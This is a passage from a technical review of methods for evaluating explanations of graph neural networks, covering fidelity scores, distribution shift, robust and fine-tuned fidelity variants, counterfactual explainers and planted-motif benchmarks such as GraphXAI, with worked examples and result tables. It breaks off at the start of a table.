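
A common explanation for a mutagenic molecule is its nitro group, which has only two edges, one from the nitrogen to each oxygen. To compute Fid−, the tester keeps these two edges, deletes the rest of the molecule and runs the network again on a graph unlike any in the training data. If the probability of "mutagenic" falls, the deleted atoms may have contained evidence that the network uses, or the network may respond unpredictably to such a small graph. Fid+ has a similar problem, because a molecule with a piece missing is also unusual. This difference between the test graphs and the training graphs is called distribution shift.

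*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* compares the accepted explanation for one molecule, taken from the larger collection of 4,337, with a deliberately wrong one. Keeping only the accepted explanation lowers the probability of the correct class by 0.627, while keeping only the wrong one raises it by 0.030. Deleting the accepted explanation lowers the probability by 0.619, and deleting the wrong one lowers it by 0.697. The wrong explanation therefore scores better on both Fid+ and Fid−. *GInX-Eval* reports a possible reason: a trained network's representations of fragments cut from a toxic molecule were closer to those of non-toxic molecules.

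In an artificial example from the appendix on robust fidelity, each graph is a dense random graph on n nodes, and some graphs also contain a particular ring through all n nodes. The network outputs "yes" if a graph contains this ring and has at least a minimum number of edges. Almost every graph in the data has enough edges, so the ring alone determines the output there. But a tester who keeps only the ring gets "no", because n edges are too few. The network does use the number of edges, and an auditor worried about unusual inputs would want to know that. The same result would mislead someone who wants to know what determines the network's output on ordinary graphs.

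### Deleting only a few edges

Robust fidelity starts from a definition that refers only to graphs that occur in the data. An explainer Ψ selects a subgraph Ψ(G) from each graph G, and the network's prediction is Ŷ. The explainer is good if, for small ζ and s,

I(Ŷ; G | Ψ) ≤ ζ, and the average number of edges in Ψ(G) is at most s.

The first quantity measures how much the rest of the graph reveals about the prediction, among all graphs in the population that contain the same explanation subgraph. It is averaged over the explanation subgraphs and is zero if the rest of the graph makes no difference. The size limit rules out selecting the whole graph as the explanation.

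Replacing Ŷ with the true label gives a second quantity, which measures whether the subgraph accounts for the task rather than the network. The two can differ, because a network that gives every graph the same answer needs no explanation subgraph, whatever the task. For two classes, the paper proves that the quantity for the task is at most ζ + h(ε), where ε is the network's error rate and h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε). An error rate of 1% adds 0.08, but the GCN in the paper's molecule experiment has an error rate of 19%, which adds 0.70 out of a possible 1. The proof also assumes that an explanation stays the same when the graph around it grows. A molecule with both a nitro group and an amine group breaks this assumption, because each group is the explanation in molecules that lack the other.

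Nobody can calculate these quantities for real data, because there are far too many possible graphs. The practical scores instead delete a random part of the explanation or its complement:

RFid+ = average of P(G) − P(G without a random share α₁ of the explanation's edges)

RFid− = average of P(G) − P(explanation plus a random share α₂ of the complement's edges)

P is the probability the network gives to the correct class, whether or not it predicts that class. The tester samples each edge independently and averages over 50 samples per graph. Setting α₁ to 1 and α₂ to 0 gives the plain Fid+ and Fid−. Setting α₁ to 0 and α₂ to 1 leaves every graph intact, so both scores are always zero. The defaults are α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.9, so computing each score removes about a tenth of the edges in one part of the graph.

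In the earlier example of a triangle with a two-edge tail, 27% of the samples lose at least one triangle edge, so RFid+ for the triangle is only about 0.15, compared with a Fid+ of 0.60. RFid− is about 0.005, compared with a Fid− of 0.10. The robust scores can rank explanations, but their size does not measure how much the prediction depends on the whole explanation.

The paper offers a guarantee for the difference RFid+ − RFid−. It assumes that each class has its own motif and that the network usually agrees with the ideal classifier, but less often on graphs that are many edges away from typical ones. It also assumes that explainers differ only in how often they return the right motif instead of nothing. Under these assumptions, the explainer that succeeds more often should get the higher score in the limit of large graphs and small errors. But the proof shows only that a lower bound on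 the score rises with the success rate, not that the score itself does. It also assumes that deleting a random share of the motif always destroys it, but a two-edge motif survives intact in 81% of samples when α₁ = 0.1. Even a complete proof would not cover networks that have learned something other than the motif, where testing faithfulness matters most.

The experiments are better evidence. Each starts from a known motif, removes up to 90% of its edges at random and adds up to 90% of the other edges. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and the edit distance, the number of edges by which a damaged explanation differs from the motif. More damage should lower the Fid+ scores and raise the Fid− scores, so the ideal correlation is −1 for Fid+ and +1 for Fid−. The motifs are rings in Tree-Cycles and grids in Tree-Grid, joined to a tree in both datasets. In BA-2motifs, each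 random graph contains either a house shape or a five-node ring.

| Network and dataset | Fid+ | RFid+ | Fid− | RFid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 0.457 | 1.000 |
| GCN, BA-2motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN, molecules | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.200 | −1.000 | −0.229 | 1.000 |
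| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |
| GIN, BA-2motifs | −0.838 | −1.000 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| GIN, molecules | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |

The robust scores are almost perfect in seven of the eight rows, whereas the plain scores are often useless. The exception is the GIN on Tree-Grid, where all four scores rank the explanations in reverse. The paper suggests that this network generalises poorly, although its test accuracy is 97%. Alternatively, the network may not rely on the grid's edges in the way the experiment assumes, in which case the motif is the wrong standard and the scores may be right.

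The good results also depend on deleting only a little. For the GCN on Tree-Cycles, the correlation for RFid+ becomes positive, which is the wrong sign, once α₁ exceeds 0.2. Robust fidelity can also fail on explanations designed to mislead, which are a harder test than randomly damaged ones. The method has the advantage of leaving the network unchanged, so it still tests the original model.

### Varying the complement

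Fang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis*, keep the explanation fixed and vary everything around it. Their method, OAR, has four steps:

1. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses graphs and then reconstructs them, on the dataset.
2. Randomly add and delete edges in the complement to produce many altered graphs.
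3. Run the original GNN on each altered graph, and measure how badly the autoencoder reconstructs it.
4. Average the GNN's predictions, with less weight on graphs that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, and compare the result with the original prediction.

If the two are close, the explanation is nearly sufficient. The weights matter because a single edit can make a graph unrealistic. For example, molecules with a broken carbon ring got low weights. A simpler version, SimOAR, omits the autoencoder and edits only a small, fixed share of the edges.

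A generative model can instead build a realistic graph around the explanation, but Fang and colleagues warn that it can add evidence that was not in the explanation. In their example, molecules with chlorine always have an amine group too, so a generative model given only the chlorine tends to add an amine group. If the GNN then predicts "mutagenic" because of the amine group, the test wrongly credits the chlorine for the prediction.

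To compare the tests, they ranked six explainers by recall, the share of the expected explanation's edges that each explainer found. The table shows, for each test, the share of the 15 pairs of explainers that it put in the same order as recall did. Random ordering would give about 0.5.

| Dataset | Plain deletion | Generated graphs | OAR | SimOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA3 (artificial) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
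| TR3 (artificial) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| MNIST-sp (images as graphs) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Molecules | 0.73 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

OAR agrees much better with recall, but recall measures agreement with expected motifs, which the GNN may not use. OAR tests the original GNN, but the autoencoder determines how much each prediction counts, which can hide some of what the GNN relies on. Suppose the explanation is a nitro group but the GNN also relies on a ring. Edits that break the ring would reveal this, but OAR gives them little weight.

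### Adapting the network to damaged inputs

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the network on training inputs with up to 10% of their elements randomly masked. The fine-tuning doesn't involve an explainer, so the same copy can be used to test every explainer. The method then applies robust fidelity to the copy, never deleting more elements than were masked in fine-tuning. If an explanation contains s of an input's N elements, the largest share of the explanation it deletes is min(0.5, 0.1N/s).

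The experiments in the F-Fidelity paper use images, time series and text, not graphs. They added increasing noise to good explanations and checked whether the scores fell accordingly. For one explainer on the image dataset CIFAR-100, the correlation between the noise level and the score for deleting important pixels should have been −1. It was 0.81 for plain Fid+, 0.20 for robust fidelity and −0.60 for F-Fidelity. On text, plain fidelity was usually about as good as the other methods, because the networks tolerated missing words. This suggests a quick preliminary check for GNNs, deleting a few random edges to see how far accuracy falls.

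F-Fidelity tests the original model only indirectly, through a fine-tuned copy. On intact images, the two networks had almost the same accuracy (73.23% for the original and 73.10% for the copy). With 10% of each image masked, the original's accuracy fell to 41.81%, while the copy's stayed at 72.97%. F-Fidelity computes its scores on masked images, where the two networks differ most. Zheng and colleagues also found that masking more during fine-tuning reduced the copy's agreement with the original.

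*GInX-Eval* deletes an explainer's highest-ranked edges from both the training and test graphs, fine-tunes the network on the reduced graphs, and measures the accuracy of this fine-tuned network rather than the original. It repeats this with increasing shares of the edges. If accuracy falls, the remaining edges could not replace the deleted ones.

The procedure includes a control ranking that deliberately puts the edges of the known motif last, so deleting its top edges removes nothing that the label depends on. On artificial graphs that contain either houses or grids, accuracy still fell when the network was not fine-tuned, which is direct evidence of distribution shift. Accuracy did not fall with fine-tuning.

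The best-known result is that several explainers, including GradCAM, Integrated Gradients and PGExplainer, did no better than random rankings. But on every dataset except one, deleting randomly ranked edges lowered accuracy about as much as deleting the known motifs. A test that barely separates known motifs from random rankings cannot show that an explainer is bad. *GInX-Eval* attributes the similarity to correlations between edges, since deleting a few edges of a motif can make the rest uninformative.

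A retrained network can also infer the class from what was deleted. Zheng and colleagues describe this problem in an earlier method for images, where the shape of the deleted area can reveal the class. Similarly, if an explainer deletes ring bonds from mutagenic molecules and side chains from the others, a retrained GNN could learn to classify molecules by what is missing. Its accuracy would then stay high even if the deleted edges had mattered to the original network.

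*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* trains new networks to focus on the explanation subgraphs. It then scores the explanations by whether this guidance improves accuracy on graphs with different properties, such as another range of molecular weights. This score measures how useful an explanation is for training, not whether it describes the original network.

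### Explainers designed for the shift

Many explainers search for subgraphs by running the network on partial graphs, so distribution shift affects the search too. *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2024) replaces each candidate subgraph with a proxy graph meant to preserve the explanation's information but resemble the training graphs. Chen, Salehi, Schafir and colleagues (2026) note that explanation subgraphs differ from training graphs in size and structure. Their paper, *Addressing Structural Distribution Shift in Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, develops the proxy approach further and reports better explanations on several datasets. The original network still makes the predictions, but on a graph that another model has completed, so the problem with chlorine and amine groups could recur.

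*Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different mismatch, which arises because explainers such as GNNExplainer multiply edges by fractions, while the network's training graphs have only whole edges. In one BA-2motifs graph, multiplying the motif's edges by 0.9 and all others by 0.3 changed a correct prediction to a wrong one, although the motif was almost intact.

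The STORE method trains a surrogate network on the original graphs and on copies with fractional edges, where edges in the current explanation get higher values than the rest. The explainer then analyses the surrogate, and the cycle repeats with a smaller explanation. With PGExplainer, the AUC for finding the expected edges rose from 0.672 to 0.758 on BA-2motifs and from 0.533 to 0.774 on molecules, but results varied widely, with standard deviations between 0.19 and 0.33 over ten runs. With GNNExplainer, the changes were small, and the AUC fell slightly on one dataset.

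A proposition in the paper states that the surrogate and the original share an explanation when both are close to the best possible accuracy and the task has a single explanation that stays the same as the graph grows. The results on molecules cast doubt on whether they share one in practice. The original network stayed accurate even when the expected edges had low values and the others had high ones, so it may have relied on the background, whereas the surrogate's training emphasises the edges in the explanation. An explanation of the surrogate could therefore agree better with chemistry but worse with the original network.

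### Gentle and severe perturbations

Small perturbations keep graphs close to the training data, but they can miss evidence that the graph contains more than once. In the earlier example, a molecule has two nitro groups and the network needs only one. Suppose that losing either N–O bond disables a group and that the explanation consists of both groups. With α₁ = 0.1, each group loses a bond in 19% of samples, but both do in only 3.6%. RFid+ is then at most 3.6% of the effect of disabling both groups, so it could be low even though the explanation is necessary.

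Deletion tests are also limited when two features always occur together. If every molecule with chlorine also has an amine group, no realistic graph can show which of the two the network uses. The tester has to separate them, which produces a graph unlike the training data.

One response is to report results over a range of deletion shares, such as 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. If one explanation scores higher than another at every share, neither redundancy nor distribution shift is likely to explain the whole difference. An effect that appears only at large shares is ambiguous, because it may occur when deletion removes the last copy of the evidence or when it makes the graph too unlike the training data.

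### Breaking every ring

Testing the weight on cycles by deleting every ring is a severe perturbation. In a connected molecule,

number of independent rings = number of bonds − number of atoms + 1.

Removing every ring from a graph changes at least one of three things: the number of bonds, the number of atoms or the connectedness of the graph. Deleting a ring bond also leaves two atoms with one fewer neighbour each. In a benzene ring, it leaves a chain of aromatic carbons, which cannot exist because carbons are aromatic only as part of a ring.

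Partial deletion does not solve the problem. Anthracene has three fused rings, made of 14 carbon atoms joined by 16 bonds, so removing every ring requires deleting at least three bonds. If the test deletes each bond with probability 0.1, it deletes three or more in only 21% of samples, and some of those samples still contain a ring. The robust score would mostly measure the effect of damaging the ring system rather than removing it.

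Several controls can help separate the effect of losing rings from the effect of an unusual graph. One is to repair the chemistry after each deletion by adding hydrogens and replacing the aromatic bonds with alternating double and single bonds. For benzene, this gives hexatriene, a real molecule. Repair removes the impossible atoms and bonds but not the changes in size and degree.

Another control is to compare edits that produce similarly unusual graphs. Using an autoencoder like the one in OAR, the tester can pair each ring-breaking edit with an edit that leaves the rings intact but produces a similar reconstruction error. The difference between their effects on the prediction is better evidence of reliance on rings than the effect of the ring-breaking edit alone. The match can be poor if the autoencoder overlooks a feature to which the GNN is sensitive.

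The tester can also train a second network with the same architecture and molecules but a label unrelated to rings, such as whether the number of nitrogen atoms is even. If breaking rings changes this network's predictions about as much as the original's, the original result may come from distribution shift. This comparison is informative only if the second network is accurate and the edits leave the nitrogen atoms in place. As a further check, the tester can repeat the test on a copy of the original network fine-tuned with random deletions, as in F-Fidelity. If breaking rings affects the copy and the original similarly, the effect is less likely to be due to a lack of missing bonds in the original's training data.

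Every molecule in MUTAG has a ring, so none of these controls makes a ring-free molecule typical of the dataset. It is safer to test differences that occur in the data. For example, a tester could remove an outer ring from a nitro compound with three fused rings, leaving two, and compare the effect with removing the same number of atoms from a side chain in another molecule. Such a test can show whether the network responds to the number of rings, but not how it would respond to a molecule with none.

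## Counterfactual tests

A counterfactual search starts from the model's prediction and looks for the smallest change to the graph that flips the predicted class. The changed edges serve as the explanation, whereas a deletion test starts with an existing explanation, removes its edges and checks the output. *GNNX-BENCH* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2023) defines the counterfactual of a graph G as the closest graph to G for which the network predicts a different class. Distance is usually the number of edges added or deleted.

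In the earlier example of a triangle with a two-edge tail, deleting any one triangle edge lowers the probability of class A from 0.90 to 0.35, which flips the prediction. The smallest change that flips it is therefore deleting a single edge, and any of the three triangle edges will do. Each deletion is evidence that the triangle matters, but none identifies the whole triangle.

Counterfactuals can also involve additions. *Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (Huang, Kosan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of formaldehyde, which a GNN classified as mutagenic. Replacing one hydrogen with a hydroxyl group (OH) gives formic acid, which the GNN classified as non-mutagenic. A deletion test could not have found this counterfactual, because formaldehyde has no hydroxyl group to delete.

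### Searching for the smallest change

CF-GNNExplainer was an early method of this kind for GNNs. Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, designed it for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, and it only deletes edges. It keeps the trained network fixed and learns a mask with one number per edge, which it rounds to 0 (delete) or 1 (keep). Gradient descent adjusts the numbers before rounding to lower the loss

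L = L_pred + β · L_dist.

The first term falls as the original class becomes less probable, and it becomes zero once the prediction has flipped. The second term counts the deleted edges. After up to 500 steps, the method returns the smallest set of deletions that flipped the prediction.

Lucic and colleagues tested it on three artificial datasets with known motifs. They compared it with repeated random deletions and with deleting the subgraph that GNNExplainer selects, which they set to the size of the motif.

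| Dataset | CF-GNNExplainer: no flip | Edges deleted | Random: no flip | Edges deleted | GNNExplainer's subgraph: no flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 21% | 2.09 | 0% | 4.70 | 55% |
| Tree-Grid | 7% | 1.47 | 0% | 9.06 | 35% |
| BA-Shapes | 39% | 2.39 | 0% | 503.31 | 82% |

Deleting the edges GNNExplainer selects often leaves the prediction unchanged, even when changing two or three edges would flip it. When CF-GNNExplainer found a flip for a node in a motif, it deleted only motif edges in at least 94% of cases. When it found no flip, one still existed, because random deletion flipped every prediction. A failed search therefore doesn't show that a prediction has no counterfactual.

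Small sets of deletions that flip a prediction also tend to include only part of its cause. Deleting one edge is enough to break a ring, for example, so the ring's other edges can be left out. Tan and colleagues found that 87% of the edges CF-GNNExplainer selected on Tree-Cycles belonged to the motif, but that it selected only 47% of the motif's edges.

Their own method, CF², adds the opposite requirement, that the explanation subgraph alone should preserve the prediction. Let p be the probability of the original class and q that of the strongest other class. Keeping only the explanation incurs a penalty of max(0, 0.5 + q − p), and deleting it incurs a penalty of max(0, 0.5 + p − q). CF² minimises the size of the explanation plus a constant c times a weighted average of the two penalties, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. For the three explanations of the triangle example, this gives:

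| Explanation | Edges | Penalty if kept alone | Penalty if deleted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge a–b | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1 + 0.50c |
| Triangle | 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 3 + 0.04c |
| Whole graph | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The triangle has the lowest total of the three if c is between about 4.3 and 50. The single edge has the lowest total below that range, and the whole graph does above it, so the explanation depends on a setting unrelated to the network. On Tree-Cycles, CF² selected 74% of the motif's edges, and 85% of the edges it selected belonged to the motif. On NCI1, keeping only the explanation preserved the prediction for 64% of the molecules with CF² and 31% with CF-GNNExplainer.

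### Counterfactuals for a whole dataset

These searches explain one prediction at a time. Huang and colleagues proposed global counterfactuals to summarise a whole dataset. Their GCFExplainer searches for a small set of k desired-class graphs that lie close to as many undesired-class graphs as possible. The set's coverage is the share of undesired-class graphs close to at least one member, and its cost is the typical distance from an undesired-class graph to the nearest member. Distance is the number of edits between two graphs, including node label changes, divided by their total number of nodes and edges.

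Finding the best set is NP-hard, so GCFExplainer uses a heuristic. It takes a random walk through the space of graphs, one edit at a time, and favours counterfactuals it has already visited often. It then builds the set greedily, each time adding the candidate that covers the most uncovered graphs. Compared with the best earlier explainers, which treat each graph separately, it raised coverage by 46.9% and reduced the distance between input graphs and their counterfactuals by 9.5%.

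Global counterfactual methods produce a list of graphs rather than patterns. Two molecules covered by the same counterfactual generally need different edits to reach it. For example, one may lose a ring while the other gains a side chain. To compare global counterfactuals with pattern weights, a tester would still have to tally which patterns the edits change.

*Towards Global Counterfactual-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2026) introduces GCSGNN, a network that learns during training both to make predictions and to generate global counterfactuals. It alters the network's internal representations instead of individual edges, which avoids searching through huge numbers of edited graphs. However, the method explains only networks trained this way, and a change to a representation has to correspond to some change in atoms and bonds before it can support a claim about rings.

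### Failed searches, noise and impossible molecules

Kosan and colleagues compared seven explainers that search for sufficient subgraphs and four that search for counterfactuals. The table shows how often three of the counterfactual methods failed to flip a GCN's prediction, and how many edges they changed when they succeeded. RCExplainer trains a network to choose which edges to remove, and CLEAR generates new graphs with an autoencoder. Kosan and colleagues ran CF² with only its counterfactual penalty.

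| Dataset | RCExplainer: no flip | Edges | CF²: no flip | Edges | CLEAR: no flip | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 40% | 1.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 55% | 17.2 |
| Mutagenicity | 40% | 1.0 | 50% | 2.8 | out of memory | – |
| AIDS | 91% | 1.0 | 98% | 5.3 | 84% | 164.9 |
| PROTEINS | 96% | 1.0 | 100% | – | out of memory | – |
| IMDB-B | 72% | 1.0 | 81% | 8.6 | 96% | 218.6 |

RCExplainer usually either flips a single edge or finds no counterfactual. CLEAR's counterfactuals are barely related to the graphs they are meant to explain. Molecules in the AIDS dataset average about 16 bonds, and CLEAR changed 165. Failure rates also depend heavily on the network. On AIDS, RCExplainer failed for 91% of molecules with a GCN but only 10% with a graph attention network.

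CF-GNNExplainer did better than CF² on two of the three node-classification datasets. However, it failed for half the nodes on Tree-Cycles, more than twice the failure rate that Lucic and colleagues reported. On BA-Shapes, CF² flipped more predictions but needed larger changes to do so.

Kosan and colleagues measured stability with the Jaccard similarity, the number of edges two explanations share divided by the number that appear in either. Adding random edges to the input changed the explanations from every method that looks for sufficient subgraphs. The explanations changed more for methods that fit a new mask to each graph, such as GNNExplainer, than for methods trained once for all graphs.

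GNNExplainer was unstable even without noise. On IMDB-B, the explanations from two runs on the same network had a similarity of about 0.18, so two ten-edge explanations shared roughly three edges. The quality of the explanations hardly varied, so Kosan and colleagues conclude that many different explanations can be equally good.

RCExplainer's counterfactuals seem much more stable, with similarities of at least 0.96 between runs on Mutagenicity. The runs may still often delete different bonds, however, because these figures compare whole edited graphs. If two runs each delete a different bond from a molecule with 31 bonds, the edited graphs still share 29 bonds, a similarity of 0.94.

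Many of the counterfactuals are not possible molecules. Kosan and colleagues checked only whether each molecule stayed connected (in one piece), a much weaker requirement than chemical validity. On Mutagenicity, about 233 of RCExplainer's counterfactuals should have been connected if they resembled the original molecules, but only 70 were. For CF², about 207 should have been connected, but none were. On MUTAG, 9 of RCExplainer's counterfactuals were connected and 11 were expected, a difference that could be due to chance.

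A flip can also be an accident of the network's decision boundary. Lucic and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to fool a network, are also minimal perturbations, and they distinguish counterfactuals from attacks by their purpose. The search is much the same for both. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026) sets out criteria meant to exclude accidental flips. The counterfactual should obey the rules of its domain, such as the number of bonds each atom can form, and most realistic graphs close to it should also get the new class.

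The paper also scores whether a flip transfers, to confirm that it does not depend on noise in one set of weights. A flip that transfers is more useful to a chemist, but when auditing a single network, excluding quirks of its weights would make the explanation less faithful, because they are part of what the network uses.

### Altering the weights instead of the graph

*How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?* (Chen, Bian et al., 2024) proposes a different kind of counterfactual test for self-explaining GNNs. If two graphs have true label probabilities that differ by at least δ, a network with counterfactual fidelity ε must give predictions that differ by at least εδ. Checking every pair of graphs is impossible, so in practice the test keeps the graph fixed and replaces the extractor's edge scores with random ones that have the same mean and spread before the final sigmoid.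 The result is the average change in the predicted probabilities over many random draws. If the change is small, the prediction depends little on the scores.

They applied the test to GSAT on BA-2Motifs and Mutag and compared it with a simulation of the ideal version of such a network, which samples subgraphs according to the scores and averages the predictions. GSAT's response was two to three times weaker than the simulation's. Yet GSAT's scores separated the expected edges from the rest on both datasets, with AUCs of 0.989 and 0.994. The scores are highly plausible, but the classifier depends on them less than it should.

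Chen and colleagues trace the problem to fractional edges. Suppose an edge has a score of 0.5 and a message crosses it twice, once in each of two layers. Multiplying by the score both times leaves 0.25 of the message. If the network keeps the whole edge with probability 0.5, the message arrives intact half the time, and the average is 0.5. They prove that even a linear GNN can't reproduce the correct average if it applies the scores in more than one layer.

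GMT-lin and GMT-sam are two proposed remedies. GMT-lin applies the scores in only one layer, while GMT-sam samples subgraphs with whole edges and averages the predictions. On a dataset where each motif tends to occur with a particular background, GMT-sam raised the AUC for the expected edges from 0.745 to 0.855. This AUC measures agreement with the motif, so the improvement is indirect evidence about faithfulness.

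The test would be easy to apply to PXGL-GNN by replacing its seven pattern weights with random ones, but the result would be hard to interpret. In the rescaled copy of the MUTAG network described earlier, the weight on cycles is 0.095 instead of 0.654, and the cycle branch's output is 6.88 times as large. Setting all seven weights to 0.143 would cut the contribution of cycles to about a fifth in the original network but raise it by half in the copy. The test would therefore affect the two networks differently, even though they classify every molecule identically.

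### One ring or both

Suppose a molecule consists of two six-atom rings joined by a single bond, 13 bonds in all, and a network classifies a molecule as mutagenic if it has at least one intact ring. Deleting any one bond leaves at least one ring intact, so the prediction doesn't change. The smallest counterfactuals delete two bonds, one from each ring, and there are 6 × 6 = 36 of them.

Gradient-based searches can struggle here because, if opening the first ring barely affects the probability, the gradient doesn't show that a second deletion would flip the answer. This may explain some of the failures in Kosan and colleagues' experiments. They also found that networks retrained on graphs without the explanation subgraphs were often about as accurate as before, which suggests that these datasets contain a lot of redundant evidence.

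A method that looks for the smallest sufficient subgraph would return one ring. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) call such a subgraph a trivial explanation, meaning that no smaller part of the graph gets the same prediction as the whole. They prove that the training objectives of GSAT, GMT and similar networks favour exactly these explanations, provided the network is perfectly accurate and its extractor either keeps or discards each edge.

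For tasks that depend on whether a motif is present, adding any part of the rest of the graph back to a trivial explanation is guaranteed not to change the prediction, and no smaller part of the explanation has this property. The guarantee fails for other tasks. For example, one network might answer "yes" if a graph has any edge, and another only if every node has a neighbour. Whenever both answer "yes", they have the same trivial explanations (any single edge), so these explanations cannot be used to tell which rule a network follows.

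Azzolin and colleagues also prove that a trivial explanation can have a faithfulness of zero, even when it has the guarantee. Let s be the share of changes to the complement that alter the prediction, and n the share of changes to the explanation that do. They define

Suf = exp(−s), Nec = 1 − exp(−n),

and faithfulness as the harmonic mean of the two. The table applies these formulas to the two rings, with deletion of the whole complement or the whole explanation as the only allowed changes.

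| Explanation | Bonds | Suf | Nec | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ring | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One bond from each ring | 2 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Both rings | 12 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

With these formulas, Suf can't fall below 0.37 and Nec can't rise above 0.63, so an explanation containing both rings gets the highest possible score. An explanation with only one ring gets zero, although that ring is enough to produce the answer, because deleting it changes nothing. In general, Azzolin and colleagues show that an explanation has some necessity only if it overlaps with every minimal reason for the prediction.

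Despite the zero, the single ring is a correct explanation in the sense that it is enough for this prediction. Someone who wants to know everything that supports the prediction needs both rings. A pattern weight avoids this choice because it refers to rings as a family, which is necessary in this molecule even though neither ring is necessary on its own.

### Testing a pattern weight with flips

If a network relies mainly on its highest-weighted pattern, the smallest edits that flip its predictions should affect that pattern more often than random edits do. A search by gradient would not suit PXGL-GNN, because it samples subgraphs before its GNNs run and the gradient can't pass through the sampling. But molecules are small enough to try every option:

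1. For each test molecule, delete every bond in turn, then every pair of bonds, and record the smallest sets that flip the prediction. Average the network's output over several samples of subgraphs each time.
2. For each pattern, find the share of these flips that remove at least one occurrence, and the share that remove all of them.
3. Calculate the same shares for all deletions of the same size in the same molecule, whether or not they flip the prediction.
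4. Subtract the second result from the first, average over molecules, and compare the order of the patterns with the order of their weights.

A molecule in MUTAG has about 20 bonds, which gives 20 single deletions and 190 pairs, or roughly 40,000 edited graphs for the whole dataset. Because the search is exhaustive, finding no flip for a molecule means that no deletion of one or two bonds changes the model's prediction. The tester should report how many such molecules there are.

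The third step matters because most bonds in MUTAG belong to rings. For a GCN on this dataset, RCExplainer's flips deleted 1.1 bonds on average. A single deletion leaves a molecule connected only if the bond is in a ring, so about nine of the 11 or so flips must have broken a ring. This is not strong evidence that the GCN relies on rings, because random deletions could give the same result. In nitroanthracene, a molecule of about average size for the dataset, 16 of the 19 bonds are ring bonds, so 11 random deletions from such molecules would break a ring about nine times.

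With more flips, the test could detect a real preference. In nitronaphthalene, 11 of the 14 bonds are in rings, so deleting one random bond from each of 100 molecules of this kind would break a ring about 79 times, with a standard deviation of about 4. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce 90 ring breaks in 100 flips.

The two-ring molecule shows why the second step counts flips in two ways. Any two of its 13 bonds include at least one ring bond, so every pair of deletions breaks a ring, and the pairs that flip the prediction can't do so more often than chance. But only 36 of the 78 pairs (46%) break both rings, and those are exactly the pairs that flip the prediction. If the flips in ten such molecules all came from breaking both rings, the probability of this by chance would be about 1 in 2,300.

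Like an ordinary deletion test, this one can't assess paths, trees or graphlets if a single bond counts as one of these patterns. It also doesn't test the effect of the elements in a ring, which the cycle branch can detect. The tester can cover these by adding edits that replace one atom with another. For example, replacing a ring carbon and its hydrogen with a nitrogen turns benzene into pyridine, a real molecule with its ring intact.

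Distribution shift is a greater concern here than in an ordinary deletion test, because a search for edits that flip the prediction favours inputs the network handles badly. Repeating the analysis with only chemically valid edits gives some protection. Molecules near the decision threshold also need separate analysis. If the probability of "mutagenic" is 0.51, almost any edit might flip the prediction, so the edits that do will resemble random deletions even if the network relies heavily on rings.

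## Benchmarks in which the right explanation is planted

Deletion tests and counterfactual searches both run the network on altered graphs, which may be unlike its training data. A tester can avoid this by generating graphs in which the reason for each label is known in advance. Testers usually build a random base graph, insert a motif that determines the label, train a GNN on the results and check whether an explainer finds the motif. Ying and colleagues introduced several such datasets to test GNNExplainer. In one of them, BA-Shapes, the motif is a house (a square with a triangle for a roof), and a node's label depends on its position in the house. According to Tortorella (2025), the standard evaluation pipeline starts with datasets annotated with correct explanations.

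Most of these benchmarks score the match by AUC or by Jaccard overlap. Suppose the triangle is the planted motif in the earlier example of a triangle with a two-edge tail, and an explainer gives the five edges these scores:

| Edge | In the motif | Score |
|---|---|---|
| a–b | yes | 0.9 |
| b–c | yes | 0.8 |
| c–d | no | 0.6 |
| a–c | yes | 0.4 |
| d–e | no | 0.1 |

There are six ways to pair a motif edge with an edge outside the motif. The motif edge has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. To calculate a Jaccard overlap, the tester has to decide how many edges count as the explanation. The three top-scoring edges include two from the triangle, and the top three and the triangle together contain four distinct edges, so the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. Counting all five edges as the explanation would give 3/5, so here the whole graph scores higher than the top three edges.

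### GraphXAI

Agarwal and colleagues built a library of such benchmarks, GraphXAI, with a generator called ShapeGGen. Its basic dataset is a single large graph, made in four steps:

1. Create 1,200 houses.
2. Attach extra nodes to each house, for an average of 11 nodes per piece.
3. Join the pieces with random edges, so that every node has either one or two houses within one step.
4. Label each node by that number.

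The generator was meant to avoid known problems with planted answers, but two remain. Four of the 11 node features depend on the label, so a network can partly predict the label without detecting houses. The paper also counts every house within three steps of a node as part of the correct explanation, although only houses within one step affect the node's label.

Agarwal and colleagues compared eight explainers with random scores, taking the top 25% of nodes as each explanation. The table shows the overlap with the planted answer and the unfaithfulness score U (lower is better). The second dataset contains 12,000 real molecules, labelled by whether they have a benzene ring.

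| Explainer | Houses: overlap | Houses: U | Benzene: overlap | Benzene: U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
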